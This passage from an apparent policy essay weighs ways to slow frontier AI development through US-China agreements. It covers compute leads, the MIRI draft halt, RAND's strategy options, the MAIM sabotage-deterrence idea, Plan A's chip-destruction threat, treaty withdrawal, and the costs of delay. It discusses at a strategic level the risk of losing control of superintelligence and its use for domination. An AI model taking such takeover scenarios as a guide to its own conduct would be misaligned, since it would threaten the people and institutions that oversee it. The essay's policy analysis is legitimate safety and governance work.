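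The European Union's AI rules are binding but don't cap training, and an American company could keep a model out of Europe while using it for research at home. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required security assessments for many public services but exempted models that companies didn't offer to the public. Neither set of rules was designed to slow the research that leads to superhuman AI.

### Whether slowing down gives away the lead

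The usual objection is that a country which slows down alone lets its rivals catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. How much the United States would risk depends on the size of its lead, which Parrack estimates at only a few months in research but nine to one in computing power.

He argues that the advantage in chips matters more. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor, which he thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That figure follows if research speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). The American company could then give up about 70% of its research compute and still match its competitor's pace.

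The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how fast the American company would lose its lead under a 15% cap. If both companies now spend 66% of their compute on research, the cap would leave the American company with about 80% as much research compute as its Chinese competitor, and it would do research about 89% as fast. The Chinese company would gain about a tenth of a month each month, so if it is now four months behind, it would need around three years to catch up.

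That estimate could change substantially if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, a possibility Parrack considers. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as OpenAI alone. A single Chinese project using all of it would work about twice as fast as the capped American company and would catch up in about four months. The estimate also leaves out AI's growing help with research, which would favour whichever side had the better models.

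A lead can also disappear overnight if someone steals the weights. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack thinks the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need the government's help. Chinese companies can also distill American models or copy their methods. So the United States can't rely on its lead even if it doesn't slow down, and a slowdown would give companies time to improve their security.

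Because Chinese companies copy American ones, an American slowdown would also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. This effect would shrink as they caught up, because they would depend less on copying. It is also hard to measure, since nobody outside China knows how much of China's recent progress came from American models.

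Parrack argues that even if research in the two countries ended up level, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over (8.5 divided by 0.5). That would be valuable for defending against cyberattacks, for example. It would be less reassuring if one side reached superintelligence first, because much better models might make up for having fewer chips.

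People also disagree about how long a country would need to slow down. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which the American advantage might allow if China doesn't pool its chips. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and no estimate of the American lead is that long. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

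## Making an international agreement hold

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to fear giving the other the lead. Such an agreement would last only as long as each important member preferred it to racing or feared the consequences of leaving.

### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they thought someone elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concluded that a halt has to cover every country.

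About 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If that share holds for all 50 million H100-equivalents sold so far, those countries have about 9 million. Together, these chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the amount used in today's largest training run, in about three days. American companies own many of them, and no single government could pool them all, but a few rich countries could mount a serious effort to develop advanced AI.

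| Party | What it controls | What it could gain | What it would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 72% of AI compute and most of the leading developers | Less danger from its own AI and from China's | Losing its lead |
| China | The strongest rival developers and a growing chip industry | An end to a race it runs with a tenth of the chips | Permanent second place, and foreign inspectors |
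| Taiwan | TSMC's factories | A smaller chance of a war over AI | Lost sales, and less reason for others to defend it |
| Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Lithography machines, memory, and chipmaking equipment and materials | A say in rules that Washington now mostly sets | Lost exports |

The countries in the last two rows have few leading AI developers, but they could do much of the enforcement by refusing to supply anyone who broke the rules. Their losses would depend on the type of limit. A cap on training would let them keep selling chips for running models, but a limit on chip production would hurt them directly, so the larger powers might have to compensate them.

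Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that other powerful states could join later. Keeping the council small could let it change the rules faster as the technology advances. Scher and colleagues propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning those that still refuse to join. They expect nearly all countries to join once those two have. That seems plausible for small countries, though some would resent rules written by two rivals.

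The two large powers face much the same choice as two competing companies. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races for fear that the other will. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If leaders believe in these dangers, governments have a stronger reason to cooperate than companies do, because a government bears much more of the harm from a disaster.

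### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump has mostly talked about winning. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing AI development, Trump said he worried about giving up America's edge over China (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day later he wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

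On the same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm AI governance. He was replying to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, so his remark doesn't rule out a joint slowdown.

Chinese state media were harsher. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who see the proposal as an attempt by the leading companies to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. The newspaper points out that Anthropic was buying huge amounts of computing power and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei wanted to keep denying China advanced chips. The chip restrictions are a serious problem for any negotiator, because a deal in which both countries slow down but the US keeps restricting China's chips offers China little unless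 it believes that racing is dangerous in itself.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini that President Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries don't yet agree on basic matters such as which models to test. He thought any agreement was "a long way" off.

The US and Chinese leaders met in Washington at the end of September and agreed on two modest steps: a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. China's statement also mentioned both steps, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

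Trump softened his tone in November, saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would seek an arrangement with China to notify each other of risks and exchange rules for testing models (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

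The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting this year. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a broader agreement but doesn't say what the guardrails are. That day Trump told other leaders that AI has "some bad elements" but that he opposes robust regulation, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports, but he also called AI an engine of growth and urged countries to adopt it more widely.

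None of these agreements limits training, research or chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The presidents expect to meet again this month in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An agreement there to slow AI development would be a surprise. The incident channel is still worth having, because a government that sees something alarming can ask about it before acting.

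### RAND's advice to keep options open

In September, RAND recommended that the United States avoid committing itself to one strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the report. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome. RAND describes seven possible strategies:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress others |
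| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements that could survive hostile AI |
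| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid development to produce safety |

The best choice depends on five unknowns: how close dangerous AI is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can jointly restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. If dangerous AI is close and countries can cooperate, a moratorium looks attractive. If they can't cooperate but can suppress one another's programmes, deterrence becomes possible. RAND would prepare for several of these cases by funding safety research, crisis plans and technology to verify an agreement now.

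*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also proposes a strategy that doesn't depend on one outcome. It would focus on avoiding strategic disaster during the AGI race, partly by making the country more resilient, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

This is sensible advice about anything that takes years to build, such as verification equipment. It is a weaker argument for delaying an agreement, because waiting also removes options. As chip sales grow, even a nearly complete register misses more chips each year, so a moratorium that is barely enforceable today could soon be unenforceable. Clark thinks the United States is in practice following the acceleration strategy and spending almost nothing on the alternatives.

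### Withholding chips, trade and access

The mildest way to enforce an agreement is to withhold what a violator needs. The MIRI draft would impose export controls on AI chips and the equipment and materials for making them, along with economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members would disrupt the violator's project.

Withholding chips works best against countries that can't make their own. China increasingly can, and American export controls give it a strong reason to keep improving. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China may buy, but Chinese companies have ordered few while they develop their own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Even so, the controls the United States uses to stay ahead now may weaken its power to enforce an agreement later.

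Sanctions would probably be enough against a small country that depends on trade with the two leaders. They would be much less useful between the leaders. Last year China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need, and ABC News reports that the United States was still trying to restore normal supplies in September. Each country can badly hurt the other's economy, which might help keep both in an agreement, but neither could expect to force the other back into one without much damage to its own economy.

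### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that raced for superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it lost control of the system or kept control and used it to dominate them. Its rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project first, with anything from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to an attack on a data centre. If every country expects this, all should be deterred from trying to take a decisive lead.

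MAIM needs no treaty or trust, which is attractive given what the two governments have said. But it requires a government to recognise when a project has gone too far. That is harder than recognising a missile launch because AI improves gradually and much of the work happens inside companies. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only roughly, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

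The threat also has to be strong enough. Suppose a country would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if rivals stopped it, and that rivals would stop it with probability p. Racing is a bad bet only if

p > G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a threat that works more than half the time is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, it has to work more than 91% of the time. Leaders who think superintelligence would bring permanent dominance will consider the gain very large, so MAIM is weakest against the governments it most needs to deter. They might still hold back if they thought sabotage could lead to nuclear war, which would make the loss enormous.

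Sabotage that works 91% of the time would be difficult. The United States has about 36 million H100-equivalents, and the largest known site, Colossus 2, has about 4% of them. Destroying half of the country's total would mean hitting at least twelve sites of that size, and more in practice because most sites are smaller. An attacker could concentrate on one company's training run, but copies of the weights might survive elsewhere. Cyberattacks are cheaper than physical attacks and easier to deny, but the security that would stop a foreign state from stealing weights would also make it harder for that state to spoil a training run.

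A government deciding whether to attack has to compare the damage D it expects from a successful rival project with the cost W of attacking, including the risk of war. If it puts the chance that the project is really that dangerous at q, attacking makes sense when

q > W / D.

If D is five times W, a state should attack once it thinks the chance that a rival's project poses this danger is above 20%. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a project that didn't. If attacking did more harm to the attacker, these mistakes would be rarer, but the threat to attack would also be less believable. Under MAIM, leaders would have to strike first based on a guess about a rival's research, whereas Cold War leaders could wait for unmistakable evidence that the other side had attacked.

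*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack because they are dangerous, and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. This approach would be safer if governments were willing to adopt it. MAIM is better as a description of what frightened governments might do anyway than as a plan for them to follow. That possibility gives governments a good reason to set up ways of reassuring one another.

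### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines deterrence with an agreement. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world moves slowly toward superintelligence, reaching it in 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. It wrote a full scenario because it thinks many proposals stop sounding workable once someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed.

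The plan has four main parts. Governments track AI chips and check how companies use them. All AI research becomes public, so countries can see what each other's companies are doing and enforce limits on them. Dozens of companies around the world then catch up with the leaders, and they improve their models slowly and together. The countries also deliberately set up "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can expect to lose its AI chips if it breaks the agreement and races ahead.

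Even if a company in an unrestricted race made its system safe, a few people, or one person, might control the world's only superintelligent workforce for months. The combination of publicity and a large number of companies in Plan A is meant to prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to do this.

Mutually assured compute destruction would make dangerous AI development easier to detect than MAIM would. Inspectors would know where most of the chips were and what they were supposed to be doing, and a secret research programme would itself be a violation. A government would be responding to undeclared chips or forbidden training, which are much easier to establish than an intention to dominate.

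Its threat is also easier to believe in some ways, because countries would have accepted it in advance and would know what to hit. A new gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so destroying the chips would give everyone time to negotiate again. But by the 2030s, hospitals, banks and armies might depend on those chips. A leader might hesitate to destroy them over a small violation, especially if the other side would do the same in return. The threat is therefore more believable against an open break with the agreement than against slow cheating.

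Enforcing the agreement could still start a war by accident. If the chance of a false alarm serious enough to set off an attack were 1% a year, the chance of at least one between 2029 and 2040 would be about 10%. At 5% a year, it would be 43%. Nobody knows the true annual chance, but clear rules about which violations justify which response and a tested hotline would lower it.

Timing is a more immediate problem. Plan A, which the group published in July 2026, has the deal happening in 2029, but the group's November forecasts put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If the newer forecasts are right, a 2029 deal would probably come too late to start from anything like today's models. The group does say that it wants something like the plan soon.

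### A halt or a slow climb

The MIRI draft and Plan A share many of the same mechanisms but have different aims. The MIRI draft would freeze progress until people know how to build superintelligence safely, while Plan A would keep moving towards superintelligence and try to control the speed.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban on new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Gradual scaling, with others able to check |
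| Research towards superintelligence | Forbidden or monitored | Public |
| Leading companies | Stop advancing | Continue slowly while dozens catch up |
| Members | The United States and China first, then every country | A US-China deal, with companies in many countries |
| Last resort | Disruption of forbidden projects | Destruction of AI chips |
| A country that leaves | Still faces disruption if it becomes a threat | Keeps the published methods but risks its chips |
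| End | When superintelligence can be built safely, possibly after decades | Superintelligence in 2040 |

Countries that want better AI would accept Plan A more readily than the halt, because AI would keep improving under it. Plan A also gives safety researchers stronger models to study. But if nobody has learned how to control superintelligence by the late 2030s, governments would have to stop a programme that was designed to continue and that by then supported much of the economy. The halt would be hard to end, because governments would first have to judge that superintelligence is safe, and nobody has a test for that. One government could judge it safe while another did not, and each would suspect the other's motives.

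Withdrawal is the hardest part of an agreement to write rules for. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would suppress dangerous projects in countries outside it, so a small country would gain little by leaving. If the United States or China left, it would face such a coalition only if the other led it. The agreement therefore holds between those two only if both still want it or fear each other.

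The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why countries sometimes stay in an agreement they could leave. Nearly every country belongs to it, though a member can withdraw with three months' notice. Members without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power and the assurance that most of their neighbours have promised not to build a bomb either. Some also depend on American protection. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea to give up plans that could have led to a bomb, partly by putting that protection in doubt. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, but the treaty survived because the other members still had reasons to stay.

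An AI agreement might not survive a similar departure. China has a tenth of the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, and could use them to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in six days. If a country with that many chips gave three months' notice and stopped obeying the rules the same day, it could complete fifteen such runs before it had formally left. The agreement would have to require a departing country to keep its chips under inspection or switched off until the notice period ended, and other members would need to be able to act if the country refused.

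The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles failed in a different way. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed about 2,700 missiles under it. Its inspections ended in 2001, and according to the United States, Russia was testing a banned missile before the end of that decade. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The United States left in 2019. An AI agreement could have the same problems if it had only two members or if its inspections ended before its limits did.

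### What builds up under a halt

If companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods during a long halt, the first model trained after it ends could be far more powerful than the last one trained before it began.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the halt. The table assumes a ten-year halt with flat spending on chips. It compares the growth in what the chips could do with the trend before AI began to speed up research, when effective compute grew about 14-fold per year.

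| What continues for ten years | Growth in chips | Growth in methods | Total | Equivalent years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, no better chips, methods improve 1.2-fold a year | 7-fold | 6-fold | 43-fold | 1.4 |
| Chips improve 30% a year, methods 1.2-fold | 30-fold | 6-fold | 190-fold | 2 |
| Chips improve 30% a year, methods 3-fold | 30-fold | 59,000-fold | 1.8 million-fold | 5.5 |

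The first row, which does not account for chips wearing out, is closest to the MIRI draft, since that draft also restricts research on better AI chips. If those research limits worked, a ten-year halt would store up less than a year and a half of progress. That is a serious jump, but much less than the decade of progress the halt postponed. A cap on training alone could lead to the result in the last row, where more than five years of progress would be available to whoever moved first.

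A halt needs limits on the number of chips as well as on how people use them, although this would cost the chip-producing countries more. With limits on use alone, governments could raise the limit in steps after the halt. If they let effective compute grow fourfold a year, it would take nearly four years to use up the 190-fold reserve in the second row. But the steps wouldn't bind a country that left the agreement, and the reserve makes leaving more tempting every year.

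Plan A should build up less unused potential for AI progress, because companies use new methods as they publish them. But its limits still keep progress below what the chips could support, and because research is public, a country that broke out of the agreement would have every method its competitors had found. This is probably the strongest reason for Plan A to put the chips themselves at risk.

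### Cheats and non-members

Critics also argue that a ban only holds back those who obey it. This is a strong objection to a ban that leaves out capable countries or can't detect large hidden projects. It is weaker if any remaining violations are small, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need years to match one of today's largest training runs, and other countries would probably find it before then.

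The other members' ability to respond matters as much. Under a halt, honest companies would have broken up their research teams and might need months to restart. Under Plan A, dozens of companies would already be working near the frontier, so a cheater would have to overtake all of them to gain a decisive lead, though it could read everything they had published. The halt is better if members are good at finding secret projects early, and Plan A is better if they will probably find some late.

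### Who would hold the power

An agreement strong enough to stop superhuman AI would give those who control it a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think continuing on the present course would open more. Under the draft, two governments would decide who may train large models and which research is legal. The two governments could relax the rules for their own armies, or call a political opponent's work dangerous.

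The United States and China would watch each other, so neither could easily use the rules for its own benefit alone. This would do less to protect everyone else from the two of them. Countries outside the Council would need seats or votes, and researchers would need courts where they could challenge a ban.

Plan A spreads power more widely, but dozens of companies with the same published methods would still have unequal power if a few of them owned most of the chips. Companies in the United States would start with about seven times as much computing power as those in China. Publishing everything also spreads methods that small groups could misuse, and as models become more capable, the plan depends more on tracking chips to stop those groups.

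### The price of waiting

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and hurt industry and financial markets. The greatest loss could be the lives that superhuman AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths. If it could somehow prevent all of them, the total would be 600 million.

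The reply is that extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a ten-year delay that led to 60 million deaths would, on average, save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. If the delay led to 600 million deaths, it would have to lower the risk by about 7 points. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the total risk at around 10%, so the delay would have to remove a small part of that risk in the first case and most of it in the second. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

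Delay would also have an economic cost. If superhuman AI raised world growth from 3% to 10% a year, a ten-year delay would leave the world about half as rich as it would otherwise have been by then. Most of that gain would arrive later if the delay ended well, though people who died in the meantime would miss it. Neither plan would remove all existing AI, so some medical research and productivity gains would continue.

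These calculations all depend on how much safer a delay would make AI, the point on which the two plans differ most. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from, a halt at today's level could leave researchers with the same problem once they had learned what they could from today's models. But if dangerous behaviour can be studied well enough in existing models, or solved mostly by theory, a halt lets researchers gain the same knowledge at less risk.
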